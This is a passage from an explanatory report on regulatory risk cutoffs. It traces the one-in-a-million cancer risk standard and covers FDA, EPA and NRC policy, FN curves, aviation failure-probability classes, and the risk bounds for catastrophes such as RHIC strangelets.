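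EPA had reason to complain about the outcome, because a National Academy of Sciences study had found that the rule could ban some pesticides while permitting more dangerous ones that did not concentrate in processing. The judges answered that improving the scheme was a job for Congress. The Supreme Court declined to take the case, and EPA officials thought that at least 32 pesticides might be banned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. *Procedures for Regulation of Pesticides* (1993), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises on how agencies work, records that Congress and the Clinton administration were by then debating a "negligible risk" standard.

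Congress settled the matter with the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which removed pesticide residues from the definition of a food additive and so from the scope of the Delaney Clause. Raw and processed food now have a single standard, a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from total exposure to the pesticide. The House committee wrote that, for cancer, it expected EPA to apply its existing definition of negligible risk. GAO, the audit office of Congress, had described that definition as an added lifetime risk of one in a million or less, calculated on conservative assumptions.

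The act also added conditions that EPA's old policy lacked. EPA must add up exposure from food, water and household use, assess together pesticides that harm the body in the same way, and normally allow an extra tenfold margin for children. These conditions reduce the danger that many exposures, each below the cutoff, will add up to a large one.

### "Below regulatory concern"

The NRC's attempt to set a general cutoff for radiation shows that a lawful policy may still fail. In 1985 Congress directed the NRC to set up a way to exempt low-level radioactive waste that was too weak to need regulation. In July 1990 the NRC issued a much broader policy, called "below regulatory concern", which could also cover consumer products, recycled materials and land at former nuclear sites.

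Under the policy, a practice could qualify for exemption if it exposed no individual to more than 10 millirem of radiation a year, or 1 millirem if the material would be widely distributed, as in consumer goods. For comparison, the average American received about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. The practice also had to keep the population's total dose, calculated by multiplying the average dose by the number of people, below 1,000 person-rem a year.

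At the Commission's estimate of about 5 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem, a dose of 10 millirem every year for 70 years carries a risk of about 1 in 2,900. That is about 350 times the one-in-a-million risk that FDA and EPA called negligible. A practice at the population limit would cause about one death every two years. The risk was small compared with the risk from background radiation, but calling it beneath concern was hard to defend to people used to the FDA and EPA figure.

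Opponents feared that radioactive waste would go to ordinary landfills and that recycled metal would end up in household goods. They also objected that doses from exempt practices could add up, since ten practices at 10 millirem each could expose one person to 100 millirem. The Commission had chosen the lower figure for consumer goods partly because it did not yet know how many exempt sources a person might encounter. Some states passed laws to keep regulating the waste. The Commission suspended the policy in 1991, and in the Energy Policy Act of 1992 Congress declared that the policy statements of 1986 and 1990 "shall have no effect". The act also protected the states' power to regulate the disposal of any low-level waste the Commission might later exempt.

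### The reform of radiation limits since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump reopened the subject with an executive order directing the Commission to reconsider its reliance on the *linear no-threshold model*, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely safe. The order also directed the Commission to reconsider the requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, and to consider fixed limits instead. According to the order, the existing models lack a sound scientific basis and lead to absurd results, such as protecting people from doses below natural levels.

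Fixed limits could be a stronger cutoff than the 1990 policy, which accepted that a dose of 10 millirem might kill somebody but treated the chance as small enough to ignore. A regulator that rejects the linear no-threshold model can say that such doses do no harm, and then has no reason to add them up across a population. That position depends on whether the science supports a threshold, and at doses this low the expected number of extra cancers is too small for most studies to detect.

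The order gave the Commission nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to finish them, so the final rules are due in late November 2026. It does not amend the Atomic Energy Act, which requires "adequate protection" of public health without giving a number and so leaves the Commission broad discretion. But in 2021 the Commission refused three petitions to abandon the linear model, and a court will expect it to explain what has changed since.

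### Germany's "practical reason"

In 1978 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered whether the country's atomic energy law was constitutional, in a case about a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar on the Rhine. The law required precautions against damage in line with the current state of science and technology. The concern was that even a plant that met this standard might harm people whose lives the constitution obliges the state to protect.

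The judges upheld the law. They reasoned that nobody can exclude every possible harm with certainty, and that a constitution requiring this would prohibit almost any technology that needs a licence. Authorities may license a plant only if, according to the best available knowledge, serious damage is practically excluded. Uncertainties beyond this threshold of "practical reason" are unavoidable, and all citizens have to bear them.

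In the American cases, the courts ask whether Congress left room for an exception to a particular rule. The German judges held that some remaining risk is compatible with the constitution itself, so a German regulator does not need to find room for an exception in each clause. But the judges gave no probability, and what counts as practically excluded changes as scientists learn more. They added that lawmakers may have to revisit their decision if new developments undermine it. An applicant in Germany therefore cannot satisfy the test merely by showing that an event's probability is below one in ten million.

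### Questions to put to a statute

1. Does the law attach an automatic consequence to a finding? If a substance that causes cancer "shall not be listed", a small risk makes no difference.
2. Do neighbouring provisions give the agency more choice? Judges may conclude that Congress withheld that choice here on purpose.
3. Can the agency use its judgment earlier, in deciding whether something counts as an additive or a source, or which test is appropriate?
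4. Is the gain from regulating trivial, or only smaller than the cost? An agency that means the second needs a provision that allows it to weigh costs.
5. Must the agency show a significant risk before it acts? If so, it needs a cutoff and evidence that the risk exceeds it.
6. May cost affect the decision about what is safe, or only the margin added afterwards?
7. Does the statute require the agency to combine exposures? A cutoff for one product or site will then not be enough.
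8. Who may still regulate what the agency exempts? States or other agencies may have powers that the exemption does not touch.
9. How clear is the text? In *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so a cutoff that rests on such a reading is now easier to challenge.

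## Choosing the number: how one in a million became the standard

A regulator with good reason to use a cutoff, under a statute that allows one, still has to choose a figure. The usual choice is a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, a figure that no scientist derived from data. FDA chose it in 1977 for residues of cancer-causing drugs in meat, and other agencies later borrowed it for quite different purposes.

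### From 1 in 100 million to one in a million

Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, traces of a weedkiller that could cause cancer turned up in American cranberries. The government advised people not to buy any, and the industry nearly collapsed. According to Kelly's *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991), the health secretary then asked the National Cancer Institute to help work out which amounts of such substances were safe.

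Two scientists at the institute, Mantel and Bryan, replied that the question had no answer until somebody defined "safe". They argued in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961) that an experiment cannot prove a complete absence of risk and can only test whether the risk exceeds a chosen level. They suggested that a risk of 1 in 100 million was low enough to count as "virtual safety", but called this definition arbitrary and said that others might be used as conditions required.

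They also supplied a method for finding the dose with such a risk. The analyst works out from an animal test the highest cancer risk consistent with the results at 99% confidence, then extends that estimate to lower doses along a deliberately shallow curve. Each tenfold cut in the dose moves the risk one standard deviation further into the tail of a bell curve. If 100 animals eat a chemical and none gets cancer, the true risk at that dose could still be as high as 4.5%, and the method divides the dose by about 8,000 to reach a risk of 1 in 100 million.

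FDA's *Sensitivity of Method* proposal (1973) adopted both the method and the 1 in 100 million risk level, which it called "arbitrary but conservative". It set how sensitive meat tests should be to residues of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a hormone that speeds growth in cattle and can cause cancer.

In the final rule of 1977, FDA raised the figure to one in a million and described a risk of that size as of insignificant public health concern. For comparison, it gave the average risk of dying in a motor accident as about 1 in 4,000 per year. Over a 70-year life, however, that risk comes to about 1 in 57. Rodricks (2019), recalling the period, credited the change to Peter Barton Hutt, FDA's chief lawyer until 1975.

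FDA gave its fullest reasons when it proposed the rule again in 1979. Many people had objected that 1 in 100 million was needlessly strict, and the agency agreed that it was "unduly limiting without substantial compensation in terms of public health". FDA wanted the highest level that would not significantly increase the human cancer risk, so that farmers and food companies could use the products Congress had meant to allow. Outside suggestions ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. FDA found it hard to choose between 1 in 10,000 and one in a million, and took the stricter level, one in a million.

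The reasons for this choice concern farm drugs and food additives. They do not show that one in a million is the right figure for polluted soil, where a looser cutoff saves money on cleanup but gives nobody a useful product.

The number also means little without the method used to calculate the permitted dose. On Mantel and Bryan's curve, the hundredfold increase in permitted risk raised the permitted dose only about sevenfold. In the example of the 100 animals, the divisor falls from about 8,000 to about 1,100. FDA later replaced the curve with a straight line, according to the National Academies Press, and on that line the same test requires dividing the dose by 45,000. For this test, one in a million on the new method is therefore more than five times as strict as 1 in 100 million on the old one.

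FDA issued another final rule in December 1987, which it later summarised as defining "no residue" by the dietary concentration that corresponds to a lifetime risk of one in a million in the test animals. The current text, in the eCFR, instead defines the term by whether the approved test can detect the residue, in line with the Justice Department's 1995 advice.

### Kelly's search for the origin

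By 1991 few people who used the figure knew this history. Kelly, a toxicologist, asked the White House, EPA, FDA, Greenpeace, two former heads of EPA and many others where one in a million came from. No official at any agency that used it could tell her. One person thought it was the chance of being struck by lightning, and another assumed that somebody liked the sound of the phrase. She traced the figure back through FDA to Mantel, who said of his own figure of 1 in 100 million, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

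She concluded that one in a million had no scientific basis. That is true of any cutoff, because data on the size of a risk can't settle how much risk people should accept. She also reported that FDA asked for comments on the figure and received only two. FDA wrote of "many comments" on the earlier figure, so both statements may be right.

Kelly's stronger objection is that FDA introduced the number as a level so close to zero that a smaller risk needed no attention, and other agencies turned it into the most that anyone should have to bear. She compared this to deciding that a car moving at one mile per hour is practically standing still, and then making one mile per hour the speed limit on highways. Congress came close to doing the same. *It's a question of balance* (Ochert, 2000) describes a bill from around 1990 that would have shut down any factory that added one in a million to a person's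 lifetime cancer risk. FDA was partly responsible for the confusion, since it had called its figure an "acceptable risk level" in 1979.

### What a one-in-a-million estimate means

The straight-line calculation is simple:

lifetime risk = potency × daily dose

Potency is the added risk per unit of dose. One way to estimate it uses the TD50, the daily dose that gives cancer to half the test animals. If the added risk is proportional to dose, as in the linear no-threshold model for radiation, the potency is 0.5 divided by the TD50.

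A chemical with a TD50 of 6.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day has a potency of 0.5 / 6.25, or 0.08. A 60-kilogram person who swallows 1.5 micrograms a day takes in 0.000025 milligrams per kilogram. The lifetime risk is 0.08 × 0.000025, or 2 in a million.

Multiplying this risk by the number of people exposed does not predict how many will die. Regulators usually choose an upper-bound potency, which the true potency probably does not exceed. They assume that a chemical that causes cancer in rats also does so in people, that the dose-response line stays straight at doses thousands of times lower than anyone has tested, and that people are exposed every day for life. The calculation also estimates cancers, not all of which are fatal. For the sweetener saccharin, FDA estimated 1,200 cancer deaths a year but called this an upper limit, with the actual number somewhere between zero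 and 1,200.

An upper bound is useful for a cutoff, because a risk whose upper bound is negligible is probably negligible too. It is less useful for comparing hazards, since one bound may overstate the risk far more than another.

### Half a part per billion

FDA's exemption for food packaging converts a one-in-a-million risk into a quantity that a laboratory can measure. The agency assumes that a person consumes 3 kilograms of food and drink a day, half solid and half liquid. If that diet contains a substance at 0.5 parts per billion, the person consumes 1.5 micrograms of it a day.

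FDA first checked the exemption level against ordinary toxic effects. In 18,000 short-term feeding studies on rats and mice, every toxic effect occurred above 1,000 parts per billion. In two-year studies of 220 chemicals, only five, all pesticides, caused harm below 1,000 parts per billion. None caused harm below 100 parts per billion, which is 200 times the exemption level.

Cancer can occur at lower doses than other toxic effects, so FDA based the limit on cancer risk. From a database of 975 chemicals, it kept the 477 that had caused a clear increase in tumours when animals ate them. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, their potencies formed a bell-shaped curve. At 0.5 parts per billion, most of the 477 would pose a lifetime risk below one in a million.

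There are many exceptions to "most". *De Minimis and the Threshold of Regulation* (Rulis, 1987), an FDA scientist's earlier analysis of 343 carcinogens, gives the share that would exceed a one-in-a-million risk at several concentrations. Rulis assumed, as a cautious guess, that one in five exempted substances would be an unrecognised carcinogen. The last column applies that assumption to each row.

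| Concentration in the diet | Carcinogens above one in a million | Expected number among 100 exempted substances |
|---|---|---|
| 5 parts per billion | About 60% | 12 |
| 1 part per billion | About 50% | 10 |
| 0.05 parts per billion | About 15% | 3 |

FDA's limit lies between the bottom two rows. On these figures, between 3 and 10 of every 100 exempted substances could have an upper-bound risk above one in a million. The true share should be lower, because FDA refuses the exemption if a substance's chemical structure suggests it may cause cancer.

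Other proposals at the time ranged from 1 part per trillion to 5 parts per billion, according to Food Safety Magazine's *How FDA's Threshold of Regulation Program Works*. Rulis rejected 1 part per trillion because laboratories could not reliably measure it, which would make the policy impossible to enforce. FDA also cited ease of measurement in favour of 0.5 parts per billion. If a packaging material touches 5% of the diet, the food it touches can contain 10 parts per billion before the whole diet reaches that limit. Most laboratories could measure 10 parts per billion, but few could reliably measure below 1 or 2.

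Eight commenters on the proposal called the limit too strict, but FDA replied that none had supplied data to support a much higher one. Another commenter wanted the calculation to use the average TD50. FDA refused because weak carcinogens have very high TD50s, so a few of them would raise the average and make the typical carcinogen look safer than it is. The agency was open to higher limits for substances that had passed cancer tests, but wanted more data first.

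It also allows packaging to contain a cancer-causing impurity with a TD50 of at least 6.25 milligrams per kilogram per day. FDA estimated that such an impurity would pose a risk of less than one in a million at 0.5 parts per billion, although the calculation in the previous section gives 2 in a million. The difference has little practical effect, because an impurity makes up only part of the substance and its concentration will be well below the limit.

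### What agencies did in 132 decisions

By the mid-1980s, federal agencies had used cancer risk estimates often enough for researchers to look for a pattern. In *Cancer risk management*, Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987) collected 132 decisions, including some proposals that agencies had withdrawn. For each, they recorded up to three figures: the upper-limit lifetime risk to the most exposed person, the number of people exposed, and the expected number of extra cancers in the population. They accepted the agencies' estimates because those were the figures available to officials.

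The pattern depended on both the risk to the individual and the effect on the population.

| Effect on the population | Agencies always acted above | Agencies never acted below |
|---|---|---|
| Small | About 4 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Large, with exposure across the whole United States | About 3 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

Above the upper line, agencies acted regardless of cost. Between the two lines, their decisions seem to have depended on cost. Agencies regulated a substance if doing so would cost less than $2 million per life saved and otherwise left it alone, though this finding rests on only 23 chemicals.

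A higher individual risk in a small population can cause fewer cancers than a lower risk in a large one. When agencies declined to act, the reason they gave most often was the small effect on the population. EPA, for example, left radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants unregulated even though the most exposed person faced a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

These lines describe what officials did, mostly under the Reagan administration. Only six of the decisions that define them date from before 1980. Until then, agencies generally treated one in a million as negligible whatever the size of the population. The looser level for small populations appeared after 1983. Travis and colleagues had few cases in which small groups of the public faced high individual risks, so they added 19 decisions about workplaces. The study could not include hazards for which nobody had estimated the risk.

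Even after regulation, the risk often stays above one in a million. A follow-up study cited by the National Academies Press found that 70% of the regulated carcinogens it examined still posed a risk above that level, and 30% still posed a risk above 1 in 10,000.

### EPA's range

EPA has repeatedly refused to set a single acceptable risk for all its programmes. Its 1990 rules for cleaning up hazardous waste sites treat lifetime cancer risks from 1 in 10,000 to one in a million as generally acceptable. Officials start at one in a million, the "point of departure", and then consider the conditions at a site. They may settle on a higher risk, in some circumstances even above 1 in 10,000. Kelly quotes a lawyer who helped draft the rules as saying that a single strict level would have ruled out many possible remedies before anyone had compared them.

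That flexibility makes decisions harder to predict. Kelly reported that cleanup levels for the same contaminant varied widely between sites, and that the target risks in EPA's arsenic regulations differed by a factor of a million. FDA has also departed from its usual figure, accepting an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000 from PCBs (industrial chemicals) in fish because the contamination was widespread and fish is a good source of protein.

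### What can justify a figure

Some people defend a cutoff by comparing it with risks people already face. About one American in three develops cancer, so an added risk of one in a million raises that chance by only 0.0003%. Ochert puts a person's lifetime chance of being hit by a falling aeroplane at four in a million. Such comparisons are a reason to tell an individual not to worry, but they don't show that an agency should ignore the risk, which may be cheap to remove or may affect millions of people.

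They are also compatible with very different numbers. In a 1979 essay reprinted in *De Minimis Risk* (Whipple, 1987), Cyril Comar compared new risks with the existing chance of dying in a given year. For an American child aged one to four, that chance was 1 in 1,425 in 1975, and an extra annual risk of 1 in 100,000 would raise it to 1.014 in 1,425. Comar suggested ignoring risks of that size for the time being, unless they brought no benefit or were easy to avoid. Over 70 years, his cutoff adds up to a risk of about 1 in 1,400, some 700 times FDA's cutoff.

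Detectability can justify a lower limit on what a regulator tries to enforce, because a rule that no laboratory can check is of little use. But it does not measure harm, as Peterson's example of the three substances showed, and it changes as instruments improve. For decades, FDA staff had written to companies that a packaging material needed no approval because nobody could detect it in food. Better instruments then began to find traces of some of these materials, which undermined the letters.

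Cost can justify a numerical threshold, but a different one for each hazard. Suppose a society will pay $2 million to prevent a death. If removing a fatal risk costs $1 per person exposed, removal is worthwhile down to a risk of 1 in 2 million. If it costs $200 per person, the break-even point is 1 in 10,000. A regulator that wants a single figure for many hazards can use a typical cost, but it will then remove some risks that aren't worth the expense and leave some that are. In the United States, it also needs a statute that allows it to weigh costs.

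Precedent is the most common reason for choosing a threshold and the easiest to defend in a dispute, because following it treats similar cases alike and lets companies plan. Rulis used one in a million because FDA had recently accepted it for methylene chloride, a solvent used to decaffeinate coffee. The US Army's guide RD-230 set the acceptable cancer risk from chemicals on a one-year deployment at 1 in 10,000, partly because that was the upper end of EPA's range and partly because it was a tenth of the risk that OSHA supported for workers.

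The strength of a precedent depends on the reasons for the original decision and the similarity between the two cases. Specialists at the 1985 workshop that produced Whipple's book generally agreed that one universal number was impractical, and none disputed Joseph Fiksel's conclusion that a risk can be called de minimis only in relation to a particular activity and the people who bear the risk. By that standard, FDA's figure is a strong precedent for another trace contaminant in food but a weak one for a waste site or a reactor accident.

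## Setting a lower cutoff when the possible harm is larger

The FDA's one-in-a-million threshold is the chance that one person gets cancer. Regulators of reactors, chemical plants and aircraft also deal with accidents that could kill many people at once, and a cutoff based on probability alone works poorly for such accidents. An agency that ignores every accident with an annual probability below one in ten million treats an accident that would kill one person the same as one that would kill a million.

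One remedy is to apply the cutoff to expected harm instead of probability. An agency that ignores a one-in-a-million annual chance of one death would then ignore an accident that could kill 1,000 people only if its annual probability were below one in a billion. The other remedy is to lower the cutoff faster than the death toll rises, so that the cutoff might be 30 or 100 times lower for ten times as many deaths.

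Momal (2014), in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, defends a steeper cutoff, one that falls more than in proportion to the harm, by comparing a 10% chance that a one-gram grain of sand falls on your head with a 1 in 10,000 chance that a one-kilogram stone does. The expected weight is 0.1 grams in both cases, yet the stone deserves far more prevention. But this shows only that weight is a bad measure of harm. If the harm is already counted in deaths, a steeper cutoff needs another reason, such as the damage a disaster does to a whole community or to the hospitals that have to cope with it.

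### Farmer's curve

In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, was dissatisfied with the arbitrary way regulators chose design basis accidents. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he proposed considering the whole range of possible accidents, each with its probability and consequences. He plotted the size of a radioactive release on one axis and its frequency on the other, and drew a line that no accident should cross.

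Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with a slope of −1 joins accidents with the same expected release. If a release of 1,000 curies once in 1,000 years is on the line, so is a release of 10,000 curies once in 10,000 years. Farmer began with such a line but then recommended a steeper one. Momal expresses it as:

V = p^0.66 × x

Here V is the weight given to the risk, p is the probability and x is the size of the release. V is constant along the steeper line, so a release ten times larger has to be about 30 times rarer. At a probability of one in a million, the formula gives a risk a weight of about 100 times its expected harm.

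Momal, who worked at IRSN, the French nuclear safety institute, asked colleagues how far the probability of an accident would have to fall to cut its risk by a factor of 2, 3, 5 or 10. Leaving aside those who simply repeated the factor, the 37 answers implied that the probability of a Fukushima-sized accident must fall about 300-fold to cut its risk tenfold. This is weak evidence for Farmer's slope, because many respondents thought they were being tested and looked for a formula, and all of them worked for one institute.

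Farmer's line also has a practical weakness, because it limits each accident separately. A plant with a hundred possible accidents just under the line passes as easily as a plant with one.

### Counting accidents that kill N or more people

An *FN curve* deals with that weakness by adding accidents together. For each number of deaths N, it gives F, the yearly frequency of all accidents that would kill N people or more. Regulators then draw a limit line on the same graph. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a Dutch university textbook, defines such a line by its starting point and its slope, which amounts to:

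F = C / N^α

C is the highest frequency allowed for accidents with at least one death, and α is the slope. If α is 1, accidents with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, and if α is 2, they must be a hundred times rarer.

The Dutch criterion for industrial sites uses C = 1 in 1,000 per year and α = 2 for each installation. Dutch regulators developed it for filling stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas and later extended it to other hazardous plants. *Flood risk evaluation*, a course text, attributes the steep slope to public aversion to large death tolls.

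In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE uses a single point instead of a line, treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. Burnup and Smith, two British safety consultants, note that the same document sets firm boundaries for individual risk but offers only guidance on risk to groups. When HSE estimated the risk around some 1,400 major hazard sites, about 50 exceeded the criterion. In *COMAH Safety Reports*, its guidance for such sites, HSE also tells assessors to take account of large numbers of people "being killed in one go" when they judge whether a precaution is worth its cost.

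Suppose a chemical plant has three possible accidents. One would kill 10 people and has an estimated frequency of 1 in 200,000 per year, one would kill 100 at 1 in 20 million per year, and one would kill 1,000 at 1 in 100 million per year. The frequency of 10 or more deaths is the sum of all three frequencies. The HSE column assumes a line with a slope of 1 through HSE's 50-death point.

| Deaths (N) | Plant's frequency of N or more | Limit through HSE's point | Dutch limit |
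|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 1 in 198,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | About 1 in 17 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The plant is well within the British limit. It meets the Dutch limit at 10 and 100 deaths but exceeds it tenfold at 1,000. An analyst who first dropped all accidents less likely than one in ten million per year would have removed the two larger accidents and missed that the plant exceeds the Dutch limit.

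Even without assuming a slope, the two countries' limits differ widely. At 50 deaths, the Dutch limit is 1 in 2.5 million per year, 500 times stricter than HSE's. *Societal risk criteria*, by the consultancy Risktec, finds a similarly wide spread among other regulators and argues that a steep slope steers designers away from plants that could kill very many people.

However, the slope of the Dutch limit means that a site with 10-death accidents may cause 0.0001 expected deaths a year, while a site with 1,000-death accidents may cause only 0.000001. A company that replaced one large site with 100 small ones, each at its limit, could raise the permitted expected deaths 10,000-fold. A factor of 100 comes from the slope, and another factor of 100 comes from having a separate limit for each site.

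These criteria also mark the limit of tolerable risk, so a cutoff for ignoring accidents has to be much lower. HSE's two levels for individual members of the public differ by a factor of 100, and applying the same ratio to accidents with 50 deaths would put the cutoff at 1 in 500,000 per year.

### Aviation's severity classes

Aircraft regulators use steps instead of a line. Engineers first ask what a failure would do to the aeroplane and its occupants, and the answer fixes how improbable the failure has to be. These are the classes in FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration:

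| Class | Effect | Must be at least | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly reduced safety margins or a little more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly reduced margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Greatly reduced margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
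| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

A failure with no effect on safety has no probability requirement. Reactor licensing has a comparable scheme, which sorts events into categories by frequency.

The figure of one in a billion is a hundredth of the target that British regulators set in the 1960s for all of Concorde's systems together. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly 10% of them to aircraft systems, which gave a target of one per ten million hours. Analysing every real failure condition against that total proved laborious, so they divided it among an assumed 100 conditions. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a worse record, about four system-related accidents per ten million hours, and presents the target as an improvement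 on it. In both accounts, the figure began as a share of an accident rate and depends on a guess about how many failure conditions could cause the loss of an aircraft.

The FAA has kept the limit of one in a billion per flight hour because aircraft designed to it have had an acceptable record. It also defines "extremely improbable" in words, as a failure that nobody expects to happen in the whole operating life of all aeroplanes of one type. The two definitions roughly agree. If 1,000 aeroplanes each fly 60,000 hours, a failure with that probability has about a 6% chance of happening at least once. For a very successful type with 10,000 aeroplanes, the chance is about 45%.

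The FAA accepts an estimate of up to three in a billion as "on the order of" one in a billion, but it won't accept a low estimate alone if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The scale stops at "multiple fatalities," which means two or more, so the same figure covers an accident that kills two people and one that kills 500.

### When everyone could die

In the 1940s physicists at Los Alamos, the American atomic bomb laboratory, considered whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the air or the oceans and end life on Earth. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. She reported that he had decided not to go ahead if the chance of such a catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and that calculations had put the chance slightly lower.

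Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that anyone made such a calculation. The Los Alamos analysis, by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, gave physical reasons why the reaction could not sustain itself. It noted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way and recommended further work, but it didn't estimate the risk or provide a way to derive an estimate. Kent asked Hans Bethe, a central figure in that work, who replied through a colleague that Compton had probably made up the number and that it was far too large. Kent thinks Compton did give the number, since he never corrected the article.

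If Compton's remark described the risk he was prepared to accept, it is not evidence of the actual danger. About 2.3 billion people were alive, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone meant some 7,000 expected deaths. He would have accepted that for the sake of the war, so his figure is a limit on tolerable risk, not a precedent for calling such a risk negligible.

The question came back in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek was trying to calm fears that the collider would make black holes when he mentioned another possibility, *strangelets*, which are lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) lists the unlikely conditions that a disaster would require. Strangelets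 would have to exist, form fairly stable lumps, and carry a negative charge (theory strongly favours a positive one), and the collider would have to be able to create them. They might then absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until they consumed the planet.

Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger. Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss and Wilczek wrote the *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* for Brookhaven, and Dar, De Rújula and Heinz wrote *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* Both groups argued from theory and from the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature. If these collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would probably not have lasted 4.5 billion years, and astronomers would see more supernovae. From the observed rate of supernovae, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz calculated that the chance of RHIC quickly destroying the Earth in its planned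 ten years was below 2 in 100 million.

Kent multiplied that bound by the population of the world:

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

That is 120 expected deaths over ten years, or 12 a year. Depending on how pessimistic its assumptions were, the committee's bounds ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, or about 0.1 to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent stressed that these are upper bounds and that the true risk may well be zero. He asked whether the bounds were reassuring by themselves, as both groups had originally claimed. He argued that nobody would have authorised the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a risk at the level of the bound is at least as bad.

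He also found plain mistakes. Dar and his co-authors had written that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". That is 50 million ten-year runs, and their bound of 2 in 100 million per run allows an expected total of one catastrophe over that time. The committee had described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Its argument from the Moon was also weaker than it looked. The committee had calculated the level of risk at which cosmic rays would have made, on average, one dangerous strangelet on the Moon in its history. At that level the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival hardly rules out that level of risk.

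Kent derived a bound for an event that kills 6 billion people from British radiation policy on waste disposal. He read the policy as refusing a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people, which scales to about 1 in 10^15 per year for 6 billion deaths. Counting the people who would otherwise live over the next billion years lowers the bound to about 1 in 10^22, though he called that step controversial. The industrial criteria diverge even more if extended to 6 billion deaths. The line through HSE's point gives about 2 in 10^12 per year and the Dutch line about 3 in 10^23, so at this scale the choice of slope matters more than any physical measurement could.

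Some officials and scientists preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroid impacts, about one in a billion per year. The bound from supernovae, 2 in a billion per year, is just too high to pass. Kent rejected the test, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that far more people die naturally.

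De Rújula, one of the reviewers, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. As a general rule this is wrong, because comparing risks requires considering the size of the harm, but he would have been right to object to anyone who presented the resulting 120 deaths as a forecast. In his paper with Dar and Heinz, he addressed a different worry, that some strangelet might escape their argument. It is always possible to invent a special property that would keep strangelets dangerous, such as that they stop growing once they reach the mass of the Earth, but the property has to be so finely tuned that it is extremely improbable.

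In a revised version of its case, Brookhaven's committee withdrew its reassuring descriptions of the bounds, declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable, and relied on theory, which it considered sufficient without the bounds. It held that well-established physical laws firmly exclude every proposed mechanism, and added that a dangerous event was more likely, though still immeasurably improbable, at the energies of older accelerators. This is a better answer to Kent, who did not dispute the theoretical arguments. But he complained that the US government had approved the collider based partly on the original version, and that Brookhaven, as far as he knew, had not tried to get it approved again.

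Kent's own limits would be hard to apply, because it is difficult to see what observation could show that a risk is below 1 in 10^15 per year. Meeting them would require an argument that the accident is physically impossible, and the project's safety would then depend on the chance that the argument is wrong. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent observes that scientists normally dismiss an idea with a 1% chance of being right, whereas even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming when the whole world is at stake. He wanted governments to agree on acceptable bounds before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment.

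## Screening out events in nuclear safety analysis, step by step

Engineers decided which reactor accidents to leave out of their analyses long before they could estimate how likely those accidents were. NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a guide for reactor applicants, describes how the first American reactor safety committee worked. The physicist Edward Teller, its chairman from 1947 to 1949, recalled that the committee asked each designer to imagine the worst possible accident and add equipment to prevent it. The members then tried to think of a worse one, and if they found a plausible accident that the designer had missed, they judged the analysis inadequate.

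### The maximum credible accident

Engineers used the term *maximum credible accident* for the worst accident that anyone considered plausible. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors before the NRC, based its rule for reactor sites on this idea. An applicant had to assume a release of radioactive material at least as hazardous as that from any credible accident, which in practice meant that much of the core had melted. A person standing at the edge of the site for the first two hours could receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body, roughly what an average American receives from natural sources in 80 years.

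The calculation assumed that the containment building would stay intact and leak slowly. A melted core inside a broken containment would release far more radioactive material, but the AEC did not consider that combination credible. In 1971 it proposed sorting accidents into nine classes for environmental reports. Class 9 covered chains of failures more severe than the design basis, and applicants did not have to discuss them because the AEC considered them very unlikely. The NRC withdrew the scheme in 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island.

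Nobody had defined a "credible" accident. Clifford Beck of the AEC staff wrote in 1959 that an objective definition was "inherently impossible" and that reviewers could never be sure they had examined every potential accident. He added that the search often made a plant safer. Both remarks still apply, because reviewers who use a numerical cutoff instead of the word "credible" still have to find the accidents.

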